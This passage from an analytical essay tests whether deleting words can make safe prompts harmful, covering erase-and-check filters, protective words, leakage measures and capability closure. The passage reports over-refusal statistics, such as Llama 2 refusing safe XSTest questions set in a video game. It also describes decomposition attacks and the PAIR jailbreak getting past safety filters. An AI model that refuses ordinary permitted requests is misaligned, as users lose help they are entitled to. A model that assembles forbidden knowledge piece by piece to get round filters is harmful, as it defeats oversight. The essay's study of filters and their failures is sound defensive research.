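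The sketch letter doesn't fit this definition. Deleting "for our comedy sketch" widens A, because every insulting letter for a sketch is also an insulting letter. The model could fulfil the shorter request by writing something fit for the stage, so the request would count as safe under the definition. It counts as harmful under the example policy because, without a stated purpose, the neighbour will probably receive the letter. The label depends on what the reader may presume, which changes when the purpose clause is deleted.

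The parts of a request that make it less harmful work in at least two ways. Words like "not" change which answers would fulfill the request. A stated purpose changes how the answer is likely to be used, though policy writers may choose to give that no weight.

### Kinds of protective part

The table gives a mild example of each kind, with the protective part in bold. Deleting only the bold words leaves a harmful request. The last example needs a different policy, against harming animals. As before, each word counts as one token, and the erase length must be at least the number of words shown.

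| Kind | Safe request | Words to delete | Modes of erase-and-check that can delete them alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | Write a letter that does **not** insult my neighbour. | 1 | Insertion, infusion |
| Verb of prevention | Help my son **resist the urge to** insult our neighbour. | 4 | Insertion, infusion |
| Adjective | Write an insulting letter to my **imaginary** neighbour. | 1 | Insertion, infusion |
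| Purpose | Write an insulting letter to my neighbour **for our comedy sketch**. | 4 | Suffix, insertion, infusion |
| Quotation | **Translate into French:** "Write an insulting letter to my neighbour." | 3 | Insertion, infusion |
| Fiction | Write **a scene in which a grocer sends** an insulting letter to my neighbour. | 7 | Insertion, infusion |
| Word that fixes a sense | How do I kill a Python **process**? | 1 | Suffix, insertion, infusion |

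English word order protects most of these requests, like the polite letter, from suffix mode. The exceptions are requests that state their purpose last, as is common, or that end with the noun that shows which "Python" someone means.

Other languages put the words that make a request harmless in different places. In German, "Schreib meinem Nachbarn, aber beleidige ihn nicht" means "Write to my neighbour, but don't insult him". Without the final "nicht", it becomes a request to insult him. A test of suffix mode on English prompts would miss this kind of false alarm.

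In "red car", the adjective picks out some of the cars. "Imaginary" and "fake" are harder to handle. *Is analogy enough to draw novel adjective-noun inferences?* (2025) describes the standard problem that one can't find fake Xs by looking for things that are both fake and an X. An adjective's effect also varies with the noun. Ross, Davidson and Kim (2024), in *Is artificial intelligence still intelligence?*, used human ratings of 798 adjective-noun pairs. People never judged a counterfeit dollar bill to be a dollar bill, but a fake watch is typically still a watch.

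Context can determine whether a fake crowd counts as a crowd. It may count if it consists of paid actors, but probably doesn't if it consists of painted dummies. After reading a description of about 50 words, people and the larger language models in the study usually reached the intended answer. Removing only the description can therefore be as misleading as removing "fake". The word also doesn't always make a request less harmful, since it's the reason for concern in "Design a fake concert ticket".

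Whether purpose or permission makes a request acceptable depends on the policy. Under OpenAI's, sensitive content such as gore is acceptable in some educational, medical or historical contexts, but restricted content, such as detailed instructions for dangerous activities, has no exception for informational or historical purposes. A user can also give permission in the request itself, for example by asking for a roast.

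*KSAFE-MM* (2026), a safety benchmark for Korean cultural risks, is stricter. Its instructions for judging answers make no exception for education, history, criticism or quotation. If a policy for requests made no such exceptions, deleting a purpose clause could never cause a false alarm, because the full request would already count as harmful.

An explanation that runs to several sentences is also harder to delete, in all three modes, than a single added phrase. "For our comedy sketch, write an insulting letter to my neighbour, a character in Act Two" gives its purpose at both ends. Suffix mode can't reach the opening phrase, and insertion mode can't remove both phrases without also removing the request between them. Infusion mode can remove both and leave the request if it is allowed to delete nine words.

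Philosophers distinguish using words from mentioning them. A request to translate a harmful instruction mentions the instruction without issuing it. OpenAI allows for this distinction by letting its model translate, summarise or classify text that the user supplies, even where it would refuse to write such text itself, provided it adds no new disallowed content.

The distinction matters in practice for people who answer hateful or false posts, since they often repeat the words they object to. Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, compared 1,826 such replies with the posts they answered. The longest run of words shared by a reply and its post averaged 3.44 words. One reply begins "The claim that the vaccine is an experimental gene therapy is inaccurate". Deleting "The claim that" and "is inaccurate" leaves the false claim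 intact. Infusion mode can remove those words, but a single unbroken deletion can't, because they stand on both sides of the claim.

Quotation marks are a poor safeguard because people often leave them out in informal writing. Readers then have to tell from the surrounding words that something is being quoted, and models sometimes missed those cues. GPT-4 wrongly flagged 4.5% of the replies when it had correctly recognised a mention, but 15.8% when it had mistaken the mention for a use. GPT-4 is an old model, so these rates are out of date, but they show why the words around a quotation matter in deciding whether to flag a reply.

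Some words fix the meaning of other words without negating or excusing anything. In "How do I kill a Python process?", "process" shows that Python is a programming language and that "kill" means stopping a program. Without "process", the question reads as being about killing a snake. The same word can be harmless or alarming depending on the words around it, and in a very short text a single word may provide all of that context.

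### Search queries that reverse the safety of their words

Search queries are short enough to make this easy to see. Mahabal, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Query Safety at Pinterest*, wanted to stop the image-sharing site from suggesting unsafe searches, such as those about drugs or pornography. They found queries whose safety was the reverse of what their words would suggest, in both directions:

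| Query | Words or parts | Whole query | Assumption that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| nude lipstick | "nude" is unsafe | safe | Monotone harmfulness |
| sexy car | "sexy" is unsafe | safe | Monotone harmfulness |
| wake and bake | each word is safe | about marijuana | Closure under combination |
| moon rock bud | each word is safe | about marijuana | Closure under combination |

Mahabal and colleagues conclude that language isn't fully compositional. This conclusion fits the idiom "wake and bake", whose meaning a reader couldn't work out from "wake" and "bake". It fits "nude lipstick" less well, because "nude" is also an ordinary name for a colour, and once we choose that sense, the meaning of the phrase follows from its words. Monotone harmfulness therefore fails for "nude lipstick" even though the phrase is compositional.

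Their system, PinSets, partly avoids the problem by looking at what else people search for in the same session. It treats each query as a single unit, without analysing the words in it, and learns which words appear in those other searches. "Instant pot meal" contains a slang word for marijuana, but people type it among searches for recipes. Starting from 20 drug-related queries, PinSets found 15,670 more, over 99% of which were about drugs. Mahabal and colleagues report that it reduced unsafe suggestions at Pinterest by 90%.

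The paper doesn't measure how often such reversals occur, but there is some evidence that they are uncommon. Mahabal and colleagues trained a classifier on the text of queries, and it worked well on the whole because the safety of most queries follows from their words. It misclassified some, including "durban poison", the name of a strain of marijuana, but these errors were few enough to store as a list of exceptions. A filter for long requests couldn't rely on such a list, since few long requests recur word for word.

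### What monotone harmfulness would make of harm

Higman's lemma, a result about sequences of symbols, implies that monotone harm would work like a keyword blocklist. The lemma is not about harm, so applying it to requests is an inference, though a short one.

The lemma is that, with a finite vocabulary, any endless list of texts must include one that is a subsequence of another. Larger vocabularies need a cleverer proof, but an example with two tokens, a and b, shows why the lemma holds for two. Suppose no text on the list is a subsequence of another, and the first is "ab". No other text can then have an a anywhere before a b, so each must be a run of b's followed by a run of a's. If the next text is "bbaaa", each later one must have fewer than two b's or fewer than three a's. An endless list would therefore include endlessly many texts with the same number of b's, or with the same number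 of a's, that differ only in the length of the other run. The shorter of any two of these would be a subsequence of the longer, so the list can't be endless.

The consequence for harm follows in four steps:

1. Call a harmful text minimal if every way of deleting tokens from it leaves a safe text.
2. Every harmful text contains a minimal one. To find it, keep deleting tokens for as long as some deletion leaves a harmful text. The text gets shorter each time, so this has to stop.
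3. No minimal text is a subsequence of another, so by the lemma there are only finitely many.
4. If harmfulness is monotone, every text that contains a minimal one is harmful.

The minimal texts therefore make up the blocklist. Steps 1 to 3 hold for any notion of harm. Only step 4 assumes monotone harmfulness, and that assumption removes every exception. To catch "Write a letter that does insult my neighbour", the list needs a sequence that occurs in that text. The request for a polite letter contains every such sequence, because it has the same words plus "not".

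A program could check a text against such a list without understanding grammar. It would read the text once, keeping its place in each forbidden sequence and advancing whenever that sequence's next token appeared. This is hard to reconcile with the fact that a single "not" can change a request's label.

The lemma gives no bound on the length of the list and no practical way to find it. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁷⁵ possible texts of 15 tokens, and a list drawn from them could be far too large to store. So the rule is like a keyword blocklist in form, but it may be much larger.

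The lemma's finiteness result adds something only if we consider texts of unlimited length. In practice, every model has a maximum input length, so it can read only finitely many texts. Any set of those texts is finite, whether or not harm is monotone, and one could in principle list every harmful text in full. But with or without a length limit, monotone harmfulness rules out exceptions such as the polite letter.

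### Fragments that nobody would read as a request

A defender of deletion filters can reply that such examples are rare among the remainders a filter inspects. Most deletions leave fragments like "Write that not my", which nobody would read as a request. Of the 512 subsequences of the polite letter, at most 64 could be harmful, because a harmful one has to keep "insult" and "neighbour" and lose "not". Many of those 64 are also broken English. A filter that labels broken fragments safe may seldom err.

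How much this helps depends on how the filter combines its verdicts. It would be enough for RS-Del, which takes a majority vote, but not for erase-and-check, which rejects a prompt if even one remainder is harmful.

Such remainders are easy to find in English because a command uses the bare form of the verb, the same form that follows "to" or "does not". Deleting the first six words of the request for a polite letter leaves the complete command "insult my neighbour". Deleting the first seven words of the request to help a son resist the urge leaves "insult our neighbour". The remainder can be clear even when most of the sentence is gone.

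Allowing only deletions that leave a grammatical constituent of the sentence would rule out some misleading remainders, but not all. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, "the boy who put the note in the book fell" contains the string "the book fell" only by an accident of word order, since the sentence is about a boy falling. A filter restricted to constituents would never inspect that string by itself. It could still inspect "insult my neighbour", which is a constituent in the polite letter example.

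The reply is weaker still for search engines, where even a one-word remainder such as "nude" is a query a user might type. It is stronger for long prompts in full sentences if the erase length is small, because a short deletion is less likely to remove a whole explanation.

Measuring how much the reply helps would require a collection of safe requests from real users, labelled under one fixed policy. Collections of safe prompts that look unsafe, such as *FalseReject* (2025), can supply difficult cases but can't show how common such cases are. For each request, researchers would generate the remainders that a given mode and erase length permit, then ask people whether they would read each remainder as a request and, if so, whether it breaks the policy. They would report the share of requests with at least one harmful remainder, because the share of remainders that are harmful could be small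 even if every request had one. Comparing people's labels with the filter's would then separate false alarms caused by the loss of protective parts from those caused by the filter misreading broken English.

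## The view that harm lies in what the requester ends up able to do

A third view is that a request's harmfulness depends on what its answer adds to the requester's existing knowledge and abilities. "Write an insulting letter" is safe under the example policy because it names no target. But anyone who receives that letter can write the neighbour's name at the top and have the letter that the policy forbids. On this view, a request can't be labelled harmful or safe from its text alone, because the label also depends on what the requester already knows and what other answers they have collected.

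### Permissible answers that add up

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, gave an early version of the argument. They describe a forbidden text w as a set of pieces joined by a structure S:

w = S(e₁, …, eₙ)

If every piece is permissible and the requester knows S, the requester can collect the pieces in separate conversations and assemble w. A filter that checks one answer at a time never processes w. Their main example is a malicious program made of individually ordinary functions. They note that Isaac Asimov had described a similar loophole in fiction, where several robots forbidden to harm people each carry out an innocent-looking step, and the steps together poison someone.

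Taken literally, the argument is too broad, because every forbidden text can be split into permissible letters. Glukhov and colleagues answer this objection themselves by noting that someone who assembles a forbidden text from single letters must already know the text, and so learns nothing from the letters. A piece matters only if it supplies something that the requester lacks. That condition separates this view from a simple complaint that texts have parts, but it also makes the view hard to apply, because a filter rarely has information about what a requester lacks.

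### Whether a filter can judge answers by their meaning

The same paper argues that judging an answer by its meaning can be undecidable, which means that no algorithm gives the right verdict in every case. The argument concerns programs and uses Rice's theorem, a result from 1953. If a property of what programs do holds for some programs and not others, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has that property.

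As a mild example, suppose a program looks for an even number above 2 that isn't the sum of two primes, and prints an insult if it finds one. To know whether the program ever prints the insult, a filter would have to settle Goldbach's conjecture, which has been unsolved since 1742. The program could run any other potentially endless search instead, and no single method can determine whether each of these searches will succeed.

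This result matters less in practice than it seems to. Glukhov and colleagues admit that it doesn't strictly apply to real systems, whose inputs and memory are limited. It also rules out only a filter that is always right. A cautious filter could reject every program it can't verify, which would let no harmful programs through but would block many harmless ones. The theorem is also about programs, so it doesn't apply to an insulting letter.

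They therefore add a second result, for answers of limited length. A translated insult is still an insult to a reader who knows the language. So if a text is impermissible, any reversible rewriting of it should be impermissible too, provided that the recipient can reverse it. Suppose that the model can carry out any rewriting, and that the filter has no information about which ones the recipient can reverse. Then any harmless-looking answer might be a rewritten harmful one, so the filter has to either forbid or allow every answer.

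The proof is valid, but it treats a possibility as enough to condemn a text. It also allows rewritings that are arbitrary lookup tables. If a table turns "Thank you for the lovely flowers" into a long insult, the insult is in the table, and the model's answer gives the table's owner almost nothing new. By the standard that made single letters harmless, such an answer is harmless too. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't cover filters that see the request together with the answer. They recommend treating the problem as one of computer security and using tools such as access controls and user monitoring.

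### The dispute over compiled secrets

US officials have long disagreed over a similar question, whether a collection of unclassified facts can itself be secret. The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) lets officials classify a compilation of unclassified items if it reveals an additional association or relationship that meets the usual standards for classification and that the individual items do not already reveal. The Federation of American Scientists reported that an earlier order had the same wording and that the US Navy had told its classifiers to pay more attention to such compilations.

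The opposite rule is older. In 1958 the Atomic Energy Commission, which then controlled US nuclear secrets, told its staff, "A compilation of unclassified information is unclassified." *Classification of Compilations of Information*, a chapter first published as an article in 1992, defends this rule for compilations to which the compiler has added no expert judgement. One of its arguments is that releasing each unclassified item does zero damage, and any number of zeros adds up to zero.

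That argument assumes its conclusion, closure under combination, because damage adds up in this way only if no two items do more damage together than apart. The chapter's practical argument is better. If an adversary can gather the unclassified items independently, classifying the finished list costs money and keeps nothing secret.

The Commission concluded that somebody had labelled the items in dangerous collections wrongly. Under the keystone principle, if a collection is secret, at least one item in it must be secret too. The principle makes closure under combination true by changing the labels. A company could change its policy in the same way. To stop people from assembling an insulting letter to a neighbour, it could forbid all insulting letters, including those addressed to nobody. It would then refuse many requests that harm no one, but a filter could safely check the pieces one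 at a time.

The line is hard to draw under either rule. The chapter cites a hypothetical case in which the location of one missile silo is unclassified but the locations of all 500 are classified. Nobody could say how a list of 23, 498 or 499 silos should be classified. Each new location adds only a little, so there may be no single disclosure at which a safe list becomes a harmful one.

### The inferential adversary and a measure of leakage

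If harm can build up gradually, a measure of how much each answer contributes is more useful than a label of safe or harmful. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024) proposed such a measure in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, where they distinguish two kinds of attacker. A security adversary tries to make the model produce a forbidden output, and either succeeds or fails. An inferential adversary tries to work out a forbidden answer from whatever the model produces, and can succeed to any degree without ever receiving a forbidden output.

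Their measure, impermissible information leakage, applies to a question whose correct answer the requester shouldn't learn. Let p_before be the probability that the requester gives to the correct answer before asking the model anything, and p_after the probability afterwards. Then

leakage = p_after × log(p_after / p_before)

The logarithm alone would measure how many times more confident the requester has become. Multiplying it by p_after gives a gain more weight when the requester ends up close to certain. The table uses natural logarithms.

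| Before | After | log(after / before) | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 2.20 | 1.98 |
| 0.001 | 0.009 | 2.20 | 0.02 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.69 | −0.17 |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | −3.91 | −0.04 |

Confidence rises ninefold in each of the first two rows, but the leakage is 100 times greater in the first. The first requester now very probably knows the answer, while the second is still almost certainly wrong. The requester in the third row is an expert who learns nothing, so the same answer can leak a great deal to a novice and nothing to an expert.

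Leakage is negative when an answer misleads the requester. In the last two rows, though, the badly misled requester has a leakage closer to zero than the somewhat misled one. The size of a negative value is therefore a poor measure of how badly the answer misled the requester.

The measure also shows how small leaks combine. Suppose one answer raises the requester's confidence from 0.1 to 0.3 and a second raises it from 0.3 to 0.9. The leaks are 0.33 and 0.99 when measured separately, but the leakage from start to finish is 1.98, more than their sum. A filter that allowed each answer to leak up to 1 would pass both.

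### A comparison with a jailbreak

Glukhov and colleagues used the measure to compare decomposition with PAIR, a conventional automated jailbreak that searches for a single prompt to get past a model's safeguards. A small model tried to answer multiple-choice questions from a test of hazardous knowledge in biology and chemistry, with help from a larger model. A safety filter checked everything the two models sent each other, and the experiment included only questions that the filter flagged when they were asked directly.

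Decomposition leaked more than PAIR in all four comparisons, which covered two small models and two subjects. With one of the models, average leakage in biology was 0.95 for decomposition and 0.43 for PAIR. These values correspond to a requester's confidence rising from 25% to about 81% and 55%, respectively. All four differences were statistically significant except the one in chemistry with the same model. Decomposition also triggered the filter less often, averaging at most 0.34 times per attack, while PAIR averaged as many as 2.07.

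These results support the view that harmless-looking answers can convey forbidden knowledge, but they come from 2024, and more recent tests better show how well decomposition works on current systems. The baseline also favours decomposition because it is the small model's confidence before it asked anything, so the gain includes any benefit the model would have had from working through the question in steps by itself.

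### The price of limiting leakage

A company could try to guarantee that no requester gains more than a fixed amount, ε, on average. Glukhov and colleagues describe a simple way to do so. The system returns the model's answer with probability t and a blank answer otherwise. A blank leaks nothing, so the expected leakage is t times what it would have been, and the guarantee holds if

t = ε / (the largest expected leakage from any single question)

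or t = 1 if that ratio exceeds 1. The cost follows directly. If blank answers are useless to honest users, the system keeps only a fraction t of its usefulness. With a worst case of 1.98 and a limit of 0.2, t is about 0.10, so nine answers in ten would be blank. Applied to every question, the rule would blank a recipe for soup as often as anything else.

Allowing several questions requires a stricter limit on each. For k questions, the total leakage is at most kε plus a term for how the answers depend on one another. If that term is zero, keeping the total over six questions below 0.2 requires a limit of about 0.033 per question, and only about one answer in 60 passes.

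The dependence term includes the AND pattern, in which harm needs both parts. Suppose the code of a one-digit padlock is the last digit of x + y, where x and y are random digits. Learning either x or y alone leaves all ten codes equally likely, so neither answer leaks anything by itself, and a rule that checks each answer separately would return both. Learning both reveals the code, which raises the leakage from 0 to log 10, about 2.30. In the theorem, all of that leakage falls in the dependence term. Assuming that the term is zero therefore excludes the hardest case for a filter that checks pieces separately.

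Cleverer methods than random blanks can do better, but Glukhov and colleagues prove a limit for every method that meets the guarantee. The amount an honest user can learn is at most ε plus two other quantities. The first is large when the honest user's question is far from anything an adversary wants to know, and the second is large when answers make adversaries more confident of conclusions that the company doesn't mind them reaching. So the guarantee need not restrict what honest users learn about soup by much, but it restricts them heavily where they want nearly the same knowledge as malicious users.

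They compare the situation to the history of privacy research. Data holders believed that deleting names made records anonymous, until researchers identified people from unusual combinations of the remaining details. The field then moved to differential privacy, which adds calculated noise to limit what anyone can learn about one person. The comparison is apt in that checking each item separately misses what the items reveal together. But differential privacy protects facts about individuals and leaves averages usable, whereas a forbidden method may be general knowledge that honest users also need.

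### Two capabilities that enable a third

Leakage measures knowledge, whereas Spera treats the same problem as one of abilities, with rules by which some capabilities produce others. The closure of a set A of capabilities, written cl(A), is A together with everything it leads to under these rules. To compute it, one applies every rule whose requirements the set meets, adds the results to the set, and repeats until nothing new appears. A is safe if cl(A) contains nothing forbidden.

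In Spera's smallest counterexample to closure under combination, two permitted capabilities, u₁ and u₂, jointly produce a forbidden one, f. So cl({u₁}) contains only u₁ and cl({u₂}) contains only u₂, but cl({u₁, u₂}) also contains f. For instance, u₁ could be having an insulting letter, u₂ knowing the neighbour's address, and f being able to post the letter to the neighbour. Spera's theorem that safety is non-compositional states only that two safe sets can have an unsafe union.

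Taking capabilities away from a safe set, by contrast, always leaves a safe set, because no rule depends on a capability being absent.

A minimal unsafe set is an unsafe set that becomes safe if any one of its members is removed. In the example, the minimal unsafe sets are {u₁, u₂} and {f}. A set of capabilities is unsafe exactly when it contains a minimal unsafe set, so the minimal unsafe sets form a blocklist. Higman's lemma gives a similar blocklist for texts, made up of sequences of words instead of combinations of capabilities. Spera applies the same test to groups of AI agents by pooling their capabilities.

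Closure under combination fails exactly when some minimal unsafe set on the blocklist has two or more members. Dividing such a set in two gives smaller sets that are both safe, though their union is unsafe. If each rule requires only one capability, every result traces back to one starting capability, so every minimal unsafe set has only one member. In this case, the OR pattern, joining safe sets never produces an unsafe one, so checking parts one at a time works.

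Testing whether a given set is minimal is easy. For a set of ten capabilities, it requires computing eleven closures, one for the full set and one with each member removed. Spera classes this test among the hardest problems in a standard family (coNP-complete), which can't be right unless P = NP, since Spera's own method computes each closure quickly. Listing every minimal set can be slow, however. Suppose f needs 20 ingredients, each with two possible substitutes. Each ingredient can then be supplied in three ways, so there are 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, minimal combinations.

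*Capability Safety as Datalog*, a companion paper also from March 2026, restates the theory in Datalog, a logical language for querying databases, so its proof fits on one line. Spera doesn't present the mathematics as new. Logicians already knew that such rules behave this way, and computer security has dealt for decades with people who combine small permissions into large ones. Spera claims originality for applying this to AI agents and mapping the safe sets. Whether the result matters for a particular system depends on whether its rules are right, which no theorem can establish.

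### Whether a safe combination must have safe parts

Although safe parts can make an unsafe whole, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) claim in *Runaway Reaction* that if a combination is safe, each of its parts must be safe too. The paper is about agent skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that people download to extend what an AI agent can do.

They give each skill a set of capabilities and define its capability space as every ordered arrangement of one or more of them. Combining skills pools their capabilities, so the combined space contains every such arrangement of the pooled set. A skill with two capabilities has four arrangements. Two such skills with no capability in common have 64 together, 56 of which neither skill has alone. The combined space includes each skill's own space, so if the combined space is safe, each skill's space is safe too.

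A simple way to test the claim is to consider a component that restrains another. Suppose one skill sends letters, and a second reads each letter first and stops any that contain an insult. Together they send no insults, but the first skill alone will send anything. The combination is therefore safe even though the first skill is not.

The theorem holds in this example only because it counts "send", with no check before it, as one of the arrangements in the combined space. That makes the combination unsafe by definition, however reliably the checking skill works. The definition treats checking as one more capability and has no term for what it prevents. The implication is true, but its premise is never met in a system that depends on restraints.

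Counting in this way is sound if the agent can skip the check, because an insult can still go out, which makes the combination unsafe. The claim is wrong if the check is enforced, so that the first skill can't send a letter that the second hasn't approved, and the example works only under that condition.

Spera's model has the same limit. In the Datalog paper's words, "safety can only be lost, never gained, as capabilities are added". Representing the letter checker would require a rule with a negative condition, that sending without a check produces the forbidden result. Adding the check would then make an unsafe set safe, which this kind of Datalog can't express. The checker cancels the harm, as the word "not" does in the polite letter. This matters to anyone who approves a whole system and then reuses its parts elsewhere, because approval of the whole doesn't show that a part is safe without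 whatever restrained it.

Zhou and colleagues tested only the other direction, whether safe parts can make an unsafe whole. They searched 4,000 public skills for pairs with complementary capabilities and chose 70 pairs for each of eight harmful outcomes. Three security scanners each passed about 98% of the chosen skills when checking them individually. Given only a harmless task, agents with these pairs, unmodified, produced the harmful outcome 17.0% of the time on average, compared with 3.1% for random pairs. This is good evidence that safe skills are not closed under combination. Zhou and colleagues did not test the reverse claim, since no experiment removed a restraining skill from a safe system.

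### Monotone in capabilities but not in words

On the third view, if restraints are left out, harm is monotonic in accumulated capabilities. Adding a capability can't make a harmful set harmless, because someone who gains a capability and loses none can do at least as much as before. But harmlessness is not closed under combination, since capabilities that are harmless separately may be harmful together.

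This doesn't make harmfulness monotone for texts, because a longer request can produce an answer that gives the requester less. For example, the word "not" in the polite letter makes the request longer but leads to an answer that gives the requester less.

If the model writes the same insulting letter with or without "for our comedy sketch", the requester could post it in either case. This view judges a request only by what it enables, so deleting the stated purpose doesn't change how harmful the request is. The example therefore no longer shows that deletion can turn a safe text harmful. Many policies depart from this view by giving weight to a stated purpose.

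The view also fits some kinds of harm better than others. It is most persuasive for knowledge that is hard to obtain and dangerous to have. But a policy may reasonably forbid a model to write an insulting letter, even though most people can write one without help and the model's letter adds little to what they can do.

Even for knowledge, monotonicity depends on the measure used. A requester's confidence in the right answer may rise from 0.1 to 0.9, then fall to 0.3 after a misleading answer. Total leakage then drops from 1.98 to 0.33, although the requester has received more answers. Spera's capabilities can't be lost in this way. The designer of a stateful filter, one that also uses earlier requests or answers, would have to decide whether the filter should track what a requester now believes or everything the requester has been told.

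## Does deleting words make safe requests harmful in practice?

A filter that deletes words can wrongly reject a safe request because the deletion leaves a request that really is harmful, or because it leaves a harmless fragment that the filter misclassifies as harmful. In tests, language models also sometimes change their answers even though the request has stayed the same. These three effects can look alike in experimental results.

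| Effect | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| True flip | The true label goes from safe to harmful | The polite letter loses its "not" |
| Misread fragment | The true label stays safe, but the filter's verdict is "harmful" | A filter flags "Write a letter that does my neighbour" |
| Behaviour shift | The request stays the same, but the model answers one version and refuses another | A model writes the polite letter, but refuses if the user says "offend" instead of "insult" |

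Only true flips are evidence against monotone harmfulness. Misread fragments are errors that better training could remove. A behaviour shift changes how the answering model responds but leaves the request's label the same. A researcher who treats every refusal as a sign of harm will mistake this shift for a true flip.

### Every short deletion from the polite letter

"Write a letter that does not insult my neighbour" has nine words. With an erase length of three, insertion mode deletes each of the nine single words, eight pairs and seven runs of three, which makes 24 deletions. Eighteen of them keep "not", and none of those leaves a request for an insult. The other six delete it:

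| Words deleted | What is left | Label |
|---|---|---|
| not | Write a letter that does insult my neighbour | harmful |
| does not | Write a letter that insult my neighbour | harmful, with a slip in grammar |
| that does not | Write a letter insult my neighbour | harmful, in broken English |
| not insult | Write a letter that does my neighbour | safe |
| does not insult | Write a letter that my neighbour | safe |
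| not insult my | Write a letter that does neighbour | safe |

So three of the 24 deletions leave text that can be read as harmful. A strict reader might accept only "Write a letter that does insult my neighbour" as a real request, but one harmful result is enough for erase-and-check to reject the original request.

Deleting words from the end of the sentence never makes it harmful, but deleting words from anywhere in it can. Of the 129 ways to delete one to three words, 22 remove "not" while keeping both "insult" and "neighbour".

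The faster variants of erase-and-check don't avoid the problem. Suppose a perfect filter checks seven of the 24 remainders at random, which is about the 30% that RandEC sampled. The chance that it picks at least one of the three harmful ones is

1 − (17 × 16 × 15) / (24 × 23 × 22) ≈ 0.66.

GreedyEC would do worse because it searches for the words that make a request safe, deleting whichever one most raises the harmfulness score when removed. With a filter that understands the sentence, the first word deleted should be "not", so the letter would be flagged in the first round. Kumar and colleagues still thought GreedyEC was unlikely to find a harmful remainder in a safe prompt, and it wrongly flagged fewer than 4% of their safe prompts.

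### Deleting the sketch letter from the end

The request for a comedy sketch has its protective part at the end, where suffix mode starts.

| Words deleted | What is left | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Write an insulting letter to my neighbour for our comedy sketch | safe |
| 1 | Write an insulting letter to my neighbour for our comedy | safe |
| 2 | Write an insulting letter to my neighbour for our | unclear |
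| 3 | Write an insulting letter to my neighbour for | unclear |
| 4 | Write an insulting letter to my neighbour | harmful |
| 5 | Write an insulting letter to my | safe |

The label changes from safe to harmful and back to safe as the text gets shorter. The two unclear rows break off just before the user gives a purpose, and careful readers could disagree about them. The label for the row with four words deleted is clear under the example policy, so any erase length of four or more produces a true flip.

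### Why questions about Marie Curie are an easy test

These two letters prove that true flips exist, but not that they are common. The published tests of erase-and-check can't show how common they are, because safe prompts like the published examples have no protective part to delete. The eight-word prompt "Describe the life and contributions of Marie Curie" has 255 shorter subsequences, counting the empty one, and no ordinary policy would forbid any of them. Nor would one forbid any subsequence of a question about how solar energy works.

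Deleting words can't make prompts like these harmful, so monotone harmfulness holds for them and every false alarm must come from a filter misreading the text. The high pass rates measure how well the filters handle broken but harmless English. Suppose 5% of safe real requests were safe only because of a part that deletion could remove. A perfect filter inside erase-and-check would reject those requests but still pass every question about Marie Curie.

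The two sets of prompts also differed in subject, with the harmful ones asking about crimes and weapons and the safe ones about topics such as Halloween and the history of the World Wide Web. A filter could tell them apart largely by topic, and deleting words from a question about Halloween doesn't change its topic.

The samples were also small. Even with a perfect score on 120 prompts, the false-alarm rate on similar prompts could still be as high as about 2.5%. Kumar and colleagues used only 30 safe prompts to test deletions of two separate blocks, which can remove an explanation from both sides of a request.

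### XSTest and its safe contexts

A harder test needs safe requests that look like harmful ones. Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) wrote 250 such questions by hand for *XSTest*, 25 for each of ten types. The types include words with a second, harmless meaning ("kill a Python process"), figures of speech, questions about history, and actions that are safe only in a stated setting, such as stealing a car "in GTA 4", a video game. Röttger and colleagues then edited the questions slightly to produce 200 clearly unsafe ones for contrast.

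The questions with a stated setting are the most relevant to deletion. Without "in GTA 4", the user is asking how to steal a car. Those three words can come at the end of the question, where suffix mode would delete them. Other contrasts replace words, as when "a Python process" becomes "a person". Röttger and colleagues don't report how many of the 200 contrasts could be made by deletion alone, so the test set shows that such flips are easy to find, but not how common they are.

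The original experiment tested models, not filters, and two of the authors read every answer:

| Model in 2023 | Safe questions refused | Safe questions partly refused | Unsafe questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, with its original system prompt | 38% | 21.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 2, with no system prompt | 14% | 15.6% | 97.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.8% | 0.8% | 23.5% |
| Mistral 7B, with a safety prompt | 9.6% | 9.2% | 87.5% |
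| GPT-4 | 6.4% | 2% | 97.5% |

With its original system prompt, Llama 2 refused 24 of the 25 questions with a safe setting and partly refused the other. It usually mentioned the game in its answer but refused anyway. Röttger and colleagues attribute such errors to lexical overfitting, in which a model learns a crude rule like "killing means refuse". Such a rule makes harmfulness monotone, because no words added around "kill" can cancel it, so the model refuses ordinary questions too.

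Röttger and colleagues consider double meanings common in everyday use, but they find the questions about fictional characters' private details contrived. They also accept that a developer might choose to refuse requests set in fiction, because otherwise a user could get almost anything by placing it in a novel. Under such a policy, the model should refuse the question with or without "in GTA 4".

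Current filters do much better on these questions than Llama 2 did. Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026) compared several in *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction*. Their ARBITER filter writes out the best harmless reading and the best harmful reading of a request before choosing between them. Their faster filter, LR-GUARD, makes the same comparison without writing it out.

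| Filter | False alarms on XSTest | Misses on XSTest |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | about 3.2% | 20% |
| Llama Guard 4 | about 6.8% | 22.5% |
| ARBITER | 4.8% | 3.0% |
| LR-GUARD | 4.0% | 4.5% |

Islam and colleagues report precision and recall for the two Llama Guard filters. The false-alarm rates in the table are calculated from those figures, assuming they cover all 450 questions. XSTest has been public since 2023, so newer filters may have trained on it or on similar questions.

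These rates are for whole questions and could be much higher inside erase-and-check. LR-GUARD's 4.0% is ten false alarms among 250 safe questions. If deletion can remove the setting from all 25 questions that depend on one, and LR-GUARD flags what remains as reliably as it flags the unsafe contrasts, there would be about 24 more false alarms and the rate could reach 13.6%.

### XSB and prompts that lose their safe element

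XSB, a larger successor, comes closer to testing deletion. In *Beyond Over-Refusal*, Yuan, Nie and colleagues (2025) used language models to draft 340 safe and 240 unsafe prompts of twelve types, then filtered and corrected them by hand. For some types, they made the unsafe prompts by removing or changing whatever made the safe ones safe. Their published example is a substitution that replaces a tangle of Christmas lights with a person, and the paper does not count deletions separately.

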